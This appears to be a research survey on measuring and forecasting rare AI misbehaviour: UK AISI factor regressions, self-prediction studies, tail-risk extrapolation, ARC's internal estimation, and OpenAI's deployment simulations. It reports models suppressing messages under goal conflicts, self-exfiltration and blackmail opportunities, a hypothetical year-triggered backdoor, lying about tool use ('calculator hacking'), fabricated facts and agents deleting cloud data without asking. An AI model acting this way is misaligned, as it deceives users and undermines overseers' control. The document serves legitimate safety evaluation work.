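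UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports that giving the model a goal multiplies the odds of the behaviour by roughly 1.5, as does a conflict between its goal and the humans'. Suppose a model suppresses a message in 10% of runs without a conflict. The odds are 0.1/0.9, or 0.111. A conflict raises the odds to 0.167, so the probability becomes 0.167/1.167, or 14.3%. The same coefficient would raise a rate of 1% to 1.5% and a rate of 50% to 60%. UK AISI describes the effect as multiplying the rate by about 1.5, which is close for rare behaviour but would give 75% instead of 60% for a starting rate of 50%.

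This is a generalised linear model because the factors' effects are added together before the formula converts the total into a probability. It is also Bayesian, since each coefficient has a prior distribution, here a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The model assumes that each factor's effect on the odds does not depend on the other factors. A brief search for interactions between factors found none that were significant.

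If a model never misbehaves, we can learn that its baseline is low but very little about the coefficients. GPT-5 took no unsanctioned action in 10 of the 11 environments, with 317 to 793 runs in each. By the 3/n rule, 317 clean runs give an upper bound of about 0.9% on the rate, so a factor that doubled the rate from 0.1% to 0.2% could easily have gone unnoticed. Järviniemi and colleagues left six models out of their main comparison because those models' results mostly reflected the priors.

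### The guard against circular analysis

The first versions of the environments typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers modified them until some appeared. This can make a circumstance seem to affect the model's behaviour when it does not. Suppose a scenario threatens the model with replacement, and the true misbehaviour rate is 4% with or without the threat. A researcher tries 20 wordings of the threatening version, with 50 runs each. There is about a 63% chance that at least one wording will produce misbehaviour in five or more runs, a rate of at least 10%. If the researcher then reruns that wording without the threat, the rate will probably fall back towards 4%, and the threat will seem to have caused the difference.

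To guard against this, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each modification on random combinations of the factors and on randomly chosen models, looking for modifications that raised the average rate across conditions, with and without a threat. This protection is incomplete because they more often sampled conditions they expected to be provocative. Goals conflicted in 75% of runs, for example, so the modifications may have suited those runs best. The researchers also acknowledge that this procedure does not make the environments resemble ordinary work.

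### Roughly equal contributions

To compare the two groups of factors, the researchers fitted the regression with no factors, with each group alone and with all 12. They measured the improvement in fit over the version with no factors by the increase in log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that a version assigns to the observed results). Suppose the strategic factors alone improve the fit by 60 units, the non-strategic factors alone by 50, and all 12 together by 100. The strategic factors then add 60 units if they are included first and 50 if they are included after the non-strategic ones. The average is 55, so their share of the total improvement is 55%.

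In the actual data, the strategic share was slightly over half on average, and between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with adequate data. It showed no clear trend as models became more capable. The largest effects came from goals, goal conflicts, instructions against misaligned actions, and instructions about independence. When goals and goal conflicts had a clear effect, they increased unsanctioned behaviour 92% of the time. Whether the action would work made little difference. This is some evidence that the models were not choosing actions for their consequences, though the cues about effectiveness were often subtle and the models may have missed them.

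UK AISI calls the even split "somewhat arbitrary", because a different choice of factors could have given a different split. The results also depend on the choice of environments. In the processor-purchase environment, recent Claude models almost never withheld the email unless there was a goal conflict, and when they did withhold it, they often asked the user for clarification first, which might be sensible. When the researchers excluded this and three other ambiguous environments, the effects of goals and goal conflicts were much smaller in the more capable half of the models.

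One of those four environments also shows how hard it is to separate incentives from demands. The model had to review transcripts for cheating and decide whether to recommend deployment. Many models recommended it without reading all the transcripts, so the high rate of unsanctioned behaviour partly measured carelessness or limited ability.

### Behaviour with an ideal band

More of a capability generally helps, but too much or too little of a behavioural tendency can be harmful. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of choosing between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best on average. An overly cautious model will take the first, and a reckless one will take the third.

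They therefore give each question an ideal band, from b_l to b_u, on a scale for the tendency. If θ is the model's position on that scale, the probability that it chooses correctly is

P(success) = A × σ(a′(θ − b_l)) × σ(a′(b_u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The first σ term is small if θ is far below the band, and the second is small if θ is far above it. The model is called bilogistic because it multiplies these two logistic curves. The steepness is a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1, where a sets the basic steepness and r is half the width of the band, so the curve is steeper for narrow bands. Setting A = 1/σ(a′r)² makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band, and it is close to 0.5 at the edges.

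For the question about money, the band runs from −3 to 1, where higher numbers mean more caution. With a = 1, a model at −1 is certain to choose correctly. The probability falls to about 90% at 0, 54% at 1 and 17% at 2. If b_u goes to infinity, so that no level is too high, the formula becomes the ordinary logistic curve for a capability.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote about 1,400 questions covering four tendencies, such as risk aversion and answering beyond one's knowledge. GPT-4.1 assigned the bands using written rubrics. The researchers then instructed 12 models to lean toward either end of a tendency, at seven levels of strength, and estimated each model's θ from its answers. In most cases the correlation between the estimates and the instructions was 0.9 or more, but for one model's introversion it was only 0.12.

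They also tested whether information about tendencies helps predict which questions a model will get right. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. On 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text provided, a predictor that used only the capabilities each question required scored about 0.68 on average. Adding tendencies usually improved the score by 0.02 or 0.03. On six benchmarks that other people had written, the gain was 0.019 when the predictor had not trained on the benchmark it was tested on, and a negligible 0.0015 when it had trained on other questions from the same benchmarks.

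These gains are small and concern correct answers, not misbehaviour. Still, the formula could be useful for safety, because an average failure rate would not distinguish a model that refuses too readily from one that complies too readily.

### Asking models what they would do

Varying a model's circumstances takes many runs. Asking the model how it would behave would take much less work, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that the answers are a poor guide to what an agent built on the same model will do. A model answering a questionnaire might be told that its company will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and then be asked whether it would. An agent in that position would be reading chat about lunch, a fire-safety policy and a cheerful email announcing the switch to a new model, with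 no mention that it could copy itself.

They identify four differences between the two cases:

- A questionnaire gives the model a short description, while an agent gets a long stream of mostly irrelevant information.
- A questionnaire usually offers a few set answers, while an agent can combine tools and actions freely.
- A questionnaire ends after one reply, while an agent goes on reacting to the results of what it does.
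- An agent's software adds memory and prompts for planning, which change how the model processes information.

The evidence that these differences matter is uneven. Small changes in wording can change a model's answers considerably, which casts doubt on any single answer. But several of the other findings are about capability. For example, prompting a model to explore several lines of reasoning raised its success rate on an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to 74%, but this is only weak evidence about whether it would deceive anyone. More relevantly, models that usually refused harmful requests in a chat often carried out the same requests when acting as agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe their evidence as preliminary and the question as still open.

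In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested models' predictions about themselves, using nine evaluations and nine models, three of which they ran both with and without extra reasoning. One evaluation measured, for each school or university subject, how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user insisted on a wrong one. The model then predicted its rate for each subject. These are the average correlations between predicted and measured rates across all the evaluations.

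| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself and given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about itself and shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the same questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, from the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

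The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that models predict better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Asking a model about itself also biases its predictions in its own favour. Where a high rate would be harmful, models given only a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved some predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the model was partly describing how it behaved before the training.

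Blandfort and Pawar had to leave out nine combinations of model and evaluation because the model never misbehaved in any test condition, and a correlation requires rates that vary. For example, GPT-5.5 never misbehaved in 24 conditions that gave it an opportunity to blackmail someone, leak secrets or let someone die. A model that predicts 0% for these combinations may be right, but the averages don't reflect that. The results don't confirm the prediction either, because each condition had 20 runs, and 20 clean runs rule out only rates above about 14%. The true rates could therefore still differ considerably between conditions. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested.

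### Whether such functions are objective

Expressing the probability as a function of context, π, removes part of its dependence on a particular mix of cases. If we know how often the coding agent in the earlier example cheats on possible and on impossible tasks, we can calculate its overall rate of cheating for any mix of the two. But π removes the dependence only for the features it includes. To remove it completely, π would have to include every relevant feature, such as whether the agent can edit the tests. This is again Salmon's requirement of a homogeneous class.

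The AI Security Institute's regression falls well short of that. Its baseline b has a separate value for each model in each environment, so it cannot give a probability for a twelfth environment. Järviniemi and colleagues ran some exact configurations 30 times each to see how much the regression missed. Even with extra features specific to each environment, the regression explained on average only about half of the variation that a perfect function of those features could explain. With the 12 standard factors alone, it often explained much less.

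They also point out that there is "no canonical choice" of how often to sample each condition. Giving every option equal weight does not solve the problem. Three of their five instructions about misalignment discourage unsanctioned actions, so 60% of runs would include discouragement. Adding a fourth such instruction would raise the share to 67% without any change in the models.

Voudouris and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows which features belong in π, but they regard this as the field's main scientific problem rather than a defect in their framework. Early thermometer makers had mistaken theories of heat but made progress because they stated their assumptions and could correct them. A list of features is likewise a hypothesis that evaluators can test and refine.

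This is a good answer to the charge that the choice of features makes the results subjective. People choose which factors to study, but whether a goal conflict raises the rate in a given environment does not depend on what they believe. The comparison with temperature is more optimistic, because the temperature of tea predicts how it will affect chocolate, mercury and a hand, whereas there may be no comparably short list of features that predicts a model's misbehaviour across very different tasks. Researchers could test this by fitting a function in some environments and using it to predict rates in others. The closest result so far is the gain of 0.019 on unfamiliar benchmarks, and in the AI Security Institute's data even environments with similar themes gave very different strategic shares.

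## Forecasts of failures too rare to observe in testing

Even if a model's circumstances stay the same, forecasts have to extend from thousands of test prompts to billions of real ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model that will probably comply with a forbidden request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts from the same source has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, but a deployment that handles ten billion prompts will contain about a hundred. The zero-failure bound doesn't help much, because a test of a million prompts with no failures rules out only rates above about 3 in a million, and a rate of 3 in a million would mean 30,000 failures in ten billion prompts.

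### Extrapolating from near-failures

A query that produced a harmless response may still have had a substantial chance of producing a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls the probability of misbehaviour on a single query x its elicitation probability, p(x). Two queries that each got one refusal might have elicitation probabilities of 10% and one in a billion, but both add zero to a simple count of failures.

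Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n meets or exceeds. In a deployment of n queries, the highest elicitation probability is usually near Q(n). A test of 1,000 queries gives direct estimates of Q(100) and, roughly, Q(1,000), but not of Q(100,000). Jones and colleagues extrapolate as follows.

1. Convert each elicitation probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line.
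2. Take the ten highest scores, and estimate for each the share S(ψ) of queries that score at least that high.
3. Fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, in which a is negative.
4. Set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a. Converting back gives Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns, and in one of them, the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of S falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues have theoretical reasons to expect this pattern, but it remains an assumption.

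Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line continues, the exponent shrinks by another third each time n grows tenfold, to 2.67 for one query in 10,000 (a probability of about 0.2%) and 1.78 for one in 100,000 (about 1.7%). For one query in a million, the forecast is 6.5%.

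The same line can also forecast the share of queries that will exceed some threshold, such as 50%, and the probability that the behaviour occurs at least once when each of n queries gets one response. This probability can be high even if no single query is dangerous, because small risks accumulate over many queries.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested older Claude models on requests for instructions on making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A model without safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They also tested for power-seeking, self-preservation and self-exfiltration (a model copying its weights or other important information elsewhere). For these, they wrote 100,000 system prompts giving the model different jobs and personalities, and had it answer questions with two options, one of them misaligned. They compared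 their forecasts with those of a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of using only the highest ten.

| Quantity forecast | Average error, line through top ten | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, harmful instructions | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, harmful instructions | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Probability of at least one occurrence, harmful instructions | 1.3 | 2.5 |
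| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The errors are in orders of magnitude, so 1.7 means a forecast is typically wrong by a factor of about 50. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by 3.5 orders of magnitude or more on average. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The line's forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, which matters because underestimates give developers false confidence.

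These are good results for such a simple method, but the outcomes the researchers measured differ from real misuse. For most of the chemical and biological tests, they used the probability of one particular sentence, or of a keyword within it, because a single pass through the model gives that probability exactly. However, many other sentences could convey the same information. In a smaller test, they sampled at least 100 responses to each query and searched them for the keyword. In that test, the forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. The multiple-choice questions have the weakness that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young found in questionnaires, since an agent's actions may differ from the model's answers about what it would do.

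The simulated deployments were also at most about a thousand times larger than the tests. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending the line a thousand times further than that. Jones and colleagues expect this to work, but nobody has the data to check it.

### Kinds of input missing from the test

The ten highest test scores are a good guide to the highest scores in deployment only if both come from the same kinds of query. Schwarzer and Niekum show how this can fail with a game in which users try to extract a password from the system prompt. Most prompts are moderately effective tricks, but 0.32% contain text that an algorithm has optimised to break the model. A test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. The line then reflects only the ordinary tricks, so the forecast is far too low.

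They prove that, for many kinds of tail, the forecast's error is approximately

forecast − actual = T + C − G.

T is noise from which queries happened to be in the test. C is the error from any curvature in the tail that the straight line misses, and it can make the forecast too high or too low. G is the error that arises when deployment includes a rare, risky kind of input that the test lacked, and it always makes the forecast too low.

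Forecasts were also too low with prompts from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

If a model's behaviour on common prompts carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, nobody who sees only the common prompts can predict the rest, even with a better way of drawing the line.

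### Training a model so that the forecast holds

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tune the model to make these forecasts more accurate. At each step, they randomly divide a large set of inputs into a small "fit set", which stands in for the test, and a large "deployment set". They draw the line through the fit set's highest scores, extend it, and measure its error against the deployment set's highest scores. They then adjust the model's weights to reduce the squared errors, with a penalty for changing the model's ordinary behaviour.

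A model could meet this objective by becoming more dangerous, for example by raising its scores on common prompts until the line reaches the rare ones. In one run without a safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking a password that the model had not trained on rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore uses a score to update the weights only when the update would lower that score.

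With this safeguard, training a small Qwen model reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, or roughly eightfold for the error itself. Ordinary training against leaks, correcting the forecast afterwards, and doing both each reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. In a second experiment, an agent crossed a grid that occasionally contained traps. The new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, and training the agent to earn more reward reduced it by a factor of 15. Correcting both forecasts as well raised the factors to 52 for the new method and 26 for reward training.

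The factor of 60 is less useful than it sounds because training also lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, and hardly anyone needs an accurate forecast of a risk that small. A version of the training designed to change the model as little as possible is a better test of forecasting. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts, where it improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

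In the first runs on WildChat, the model's replies collapsed because the penalty for changing ordinary behaviour applied to the wrong token. The method also needs a training set as large as the deployment's inputs, including the rare kinds, so it mainly suits developers who will later make many forecasts from small tests. A model might also learn to lower its score without becoming safer, because the score covered only the first token of a reply. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer continuations from each version of a four-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 of them and the retrained version in none, which is reassuring about that loophole. However, the improved forecast applies only to the retrained model, and the original's rare failures remain as hard to predict as before.

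### Estimating small probabilities from a model's internals

A research group, the Alignment Research Center, hopes to avoid extrapolating from a model's observed behaviour. In 2024 the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* defined the problem as estimating

P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D.

Here M is the model, D is a distribution of inputs, and C is a program that returns 1 if the model's output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. M is deterministic, but Hilton (2025) points out in *Low probability estimation* that the sampler's random bits can be counted as part of the input.

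Hilton imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes from its input that the year is 2032. To trigger the bad behaviour, testers would have to write documents that seem to come from 2032, and a capable model might detect inconsistencies in them. Someone who could read the model's internals might instead find three neurons that each respond to one clue, and see that the model would misbehave if all three fired. They could then estimate how often all three fire without finding an input that makes this happen. For example, if a catastrophe requires 20 features to be active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs, the estimate is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. This assumes that the features are independent; if the same 1% of inputs activated all 20, the true figure would be 1%.

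### Early results on small transformers

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared several methods on language models with one, two and four layers. The event standing in for a catastrophe was a particular token becoming the model's top choice for the next token. The inputs were random sequences of items such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. Wu and Hilton chose tokens that had between a one-in-a-billion and a one-in-100,000 chance of being the top choice. They allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these events even once.

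Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution in which the event is more common, then corrects for the change. If p(x) is an input's original probability and q(x) its new one, each occurrence counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. Suppose a model misbehaves on 30% of prompts that contain a certain word, and never otherwise, and that one prompt in a million contains the word. A tester who puts the word in half of 10,000 prompts will see about 1,500 misbehaviours. Each counts as 0.000001/0.5, or 2 in a million, so the estimate is 1,500 × 0.000002 / 10,000, or 3 in 10 million, which is the true rate. But the tester has to know which word to add. Wu and Hilton searched for inputs more likely to produce the event by using gradients, which indicate how changing each input token would affect the output.

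Activation extrapolation can estimate the probability of an event without finding any input that causes it. Wu and Hilton ran the model on ordinary inputs, recorded the activations (the numbers inside the network) just before the output, and split each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts. They combined every first part with every second part, so that 65,000 runs gave about four billion artificial sets of activations, and counted how many would produce the target token. This works well only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

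Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted the methods' estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without that adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that produced them, while activation extrapolation tended to overestimate.

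Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If a tenth of activations pass a first threshold on the way to the target, a tenth of those pass a second, and so on through six thresholds, the probability is one in a million. The method's estimates were less biased overall, but more scattered from token to token. It generally did best when over- and underestimates were penalised about equally. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, activation extrapolation did best because it tends to overestimate. The best estimator therefore depends on how each kind of error is penalised, although the probability itself does not. Even the "true" values are uncertain for the rarest tokens, since they come from about 4.3 billion runs, in which a one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times.

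All these experiments concern a single output token. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies importance sampling to whole responses, drawn from a version of the model steered towards unsafe behaviour. It also uses extreme value theory to forecast the worst risk among unseen queries. However, it used 30% of its 7,725 queries for testing and 70% for deployment, so the deployment set was little more than twice as large as the test set.

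### The programme in 2026

Although importance sampling did better in 2024, the Alignment Research Center still prefers methods that use a model's internals, because some triggers may be practically impossible to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a chosen hash is infeasible, but we can easily estimate the probability of that hash by treating the outputs as random.

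The group's main recent result is for much simpler networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that starts from an exact description of the input distribution. The method calculates, layer by layer, the averages of the activations, how they vary together, and how far they depart from a bell curve, without running any inputs through the network. With about as much arithmetic as 5,695 ordinary samples, it estimated probabilities of around 2 in a million with a typical error below 30%. Ordinary sampling with the same amount of arithmetic would almost always give an estimate of zero.

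The method is not yet useful for real models, because its calculations miss structure that a network acquires in training. In a simple example from the 2024 proposal, one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next computes the same function again and checks whether the two answers match. The answers always match, but an estimator that treats them as independent coin flips will put the probability of a match at 50%.

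The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the random network to the base case of a proof by induction. The next step would be to update the estimator throughout training, using "advice" about each new structure that appears in the weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says the group doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of how to do this. *Returning to ARC* (2026) announces a new executive director who will spend six months mainly on this research, and predicts that the group will grow quickly.

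### An exact quantity and a chosen distribution

M, D and C together determine the exact probability of catastrophe, just as a program and its operational profile determine the program's probability of failure. In that sense, this probability is as objective as the trillionth digit of pi, and it exists whether or not any theory of propensities is correct.

The choice of D brings back the reference class problem. A uniform distribution over all possible inputs includes every catastrophic one, but nearly all of the inputs are gibberish that no user will type. The 2024 proposal suggests using whatever procedure a red team follows to generate attacks, even if it seldom finds one that works. For the 2032 example, Hilton suggests randomising details such as the president's name, in the hope that some combinations will convince the model. None of these distributions necessarily matches what users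 type. *A Mike's-Eye View* accepts that no analysis of a model can reveal how often people ask for help with homework rather than relationships, so someone has to measure it.

An approximate D that is good enough for forecasting common failures may be useless for rare ones. Suppose two distributions differ only in that one includes, once in every ten million prompts, a kind of prompt on which the model always misbehaves. Samples of 100,000 prompts from each would almost certainly not reveal the difference, but over ten billion prompts, that distribution would produce about 1,000 more failures than the other. Schwarzer and Niekum prove more generally that no matter how close two distributions are by some standard measures, their highest risk scores can be arbitrarily far apart if the deployment is large enough.

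Even when D is fixed and the probability has an exact value, an estimate of it may only be a credence. The 2024 proposal gives the example of a function with N possible inputs that is equally likely to return 1 for exactly one input or for none, where working out which is too hard. A reasonable estimate of the probability that a random input gives 1 is 1/(2N), although the true value is either 0 or 1/N. The estimate is right on average over functions generated in this way, so it depends on a reference class of functions as well as a distribution of inputs. For a trained model, the class of networks with random weights would be a very poor choice, because trained weights are not random.

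## Predicted and observed rates in deployed systems

OpenAI forecasts how often a new model will misbehave based on records of how people used its last one. These records give it a fairly good idea of what people will type into the new model. After the release, OpenAI counts how often the model misbehaved. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for ChatGPT's reasoning models up to GPT-5.4.

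### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method, deployment simulation, has five steps.

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before, and add any to the list.
4. Have a judge check each reply for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies that contain a given kind is the forecast for it.
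5. After the release, apply the same judge to the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

A program's failure probability is p = the sum of Q(x) f(x). The simulation takes f from the new model and Q, the operational profile, from the old model's users. Williams and colleagues write X → Y for a simulation in which model X answers conversations from the deployment of model Y, so they write their forecast for GPT-5.4 as 5.4 → 5.2.

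The judge, a version of GPT-5, looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned disallowed content, such as harassment or extremist propaganda. Most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results. One of these, "calculator hacking", first appeared in GPT-5.1, which did sums with its web browser tool while acting as if it were searching for information. The data came from about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4.

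Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered predictions on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, when the model was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the observed rates until the next day.

### How good the forecasts were

These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

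| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between predicted and observed rates across 60 forecasts for three models. The median error was a factor of 1.5.

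A high correlation is easy to achieve here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts more than a hundred times as often as it said in its reasoning that it was being tested. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and about 0.87 for forecasts that reuse GPT-5.2's rates.

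Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is a harder test. Among disallowed-content rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was correct in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of its six misses were for extremism, where it found no failures in any of the models and so predicted no change. With small changes included, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16.

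Williams and colleagues had also registered the hypothesis that the simulation would predict GPT-5.4's rates better than GPT-5.2's rates did. The data did not support it. They scored each forecast p by

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

where the judge found the behaviour in K of N real replies. A lower score means that the forecast made the observed count less surprising. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Its success on lying about tools and its failure on fabricated facts almost cancelled out. Its next biggest failure was calculator hacking, which it put at 1.7 per 100,000 when the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. It had predicted a steep fall in a behaviour that in fact tripled.

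The simulation was more accurate than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This is a real advantage, because large changes matter most to a developer. But the comparison is a little unfair to the old rates, which assume no change and so are bound to do badly on categories selected for having changed. Nobody knows before the release which categories will change that much.

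After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found two mistakes in the figures they had registered for comparison, both of which favoured the simulation. One made the usual test look worse than it was, and the other gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting them raised the p-value for the simulation's advantage over the usual test at predicting exact rates from 0.006 to 0.047, and the team no longer calls that result confirmatory.

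Another prediction was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment at a rate above about 0.003%. An automated search of the real conversations found none. A behaviour with that rate would occur 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, and the probability of it occurring fewer than ten times is about 0.5%. The conclusion depends on the search detecting any new behaviour that occurs at least ten times, and there is little evidence that it does. The search would have found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, but that behaviour was fairly common.

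### Changed conversations and a changed environment

A forecast can be wrong because people have different conversations with the new model, or because the simulation differs from the real service in some other way. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment.

| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| 5.4 → 5.2 with 5.4 → 5.4 | The conversations |
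| 5.4 → 5.4 with GPT-5.4's real replies | The environment, such as the tools and the sampling software |
| 5.4 → 5.2 with GPT-5.4's real replies | Both |

This is in effect an experiment on the trial description. The weights are the same, so any difference in the rates beyond chance must come from something else in the description. For the worst forecasts, the difference came mainly from the environment. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The change of conversations can therefore explain at most that factor in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking, which leaves a factor of at least eight for the environment.

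Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between their sampling software and the production software, which they have since fixed. If they are right, "GPT-5.4 answering a typical ChatGPT conversation" did not describe the conditions fully enough to determine the rate of calculator hacking even to within a factor of eight.

The simulation had improved by July 2026. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment, though several of the misalignment errors were too large to be due to chance. OpenAI now also compares one simulation with another, such as 5.6 → 5.5 with 5.5 → 5.5, so that a bias affecting both models equally cancels out. It could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the simulation had changed too much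 since then.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Agents' environments are much harder to copy. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may use tools hundreds of times in one task, and the results depend on files and services that may have changed since. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage OpenAI wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tool results, using about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI's staff.

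This simulator received the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. Another model saw a real and a simulated continuation of each task and guessed which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them. A model that could not tell the two apart would choose the simulated one 50% of the time.

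In 2026 OpenAI used this method to predict that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's use of the model. This is some confirmation of the forecast, but forecasting was easier because some of the replayed tasks came from people using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol rather than the old model.

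### Drift within one deployment

Williams and colleagues also compared the observed rates from week to week while the same model was in use. For the median category, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than it changed between that model and the next, though the largest changes were between models.

Some of this variation must be chance. The GPT-5.2 sample contained about 200,000 conversations over 52 days, or roughly 27,000 a week. At the observed self-harm rate of 5 per 100,000, a week's sample would contain one or two cases on average, and could easily contain none or three. Concealed uncertainty (presenting doubtful information as certain) occurred at a rate of 244 per 100,000. That is about 66 cases a week with a standard deviation of eight, so a doubling would need an explanation other than chance.

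OpenAI also changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before each conversation) and made other adjustments while the models were in use. Users' requests presumably changed too, for example over the December holidays. In the formula above, changing the requests alters Q, and changing the system prompt alters f. Either can change the overall rate even if the weights stay the same.

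Whether GPT-5.2 has a stable probability of harassing someone therefore depends on how the trial is described. If the description fixes the weights, the system prompt, the tools and the mix of conversations, there is no obvious reason for the probability to drift. "A reply by GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT" fixes only the weights, so it probably has no single probability of harassment. The rate over the whole deployment correctly averages what happened, but it predicts next month's rate only if next month's conditions resemble the average.

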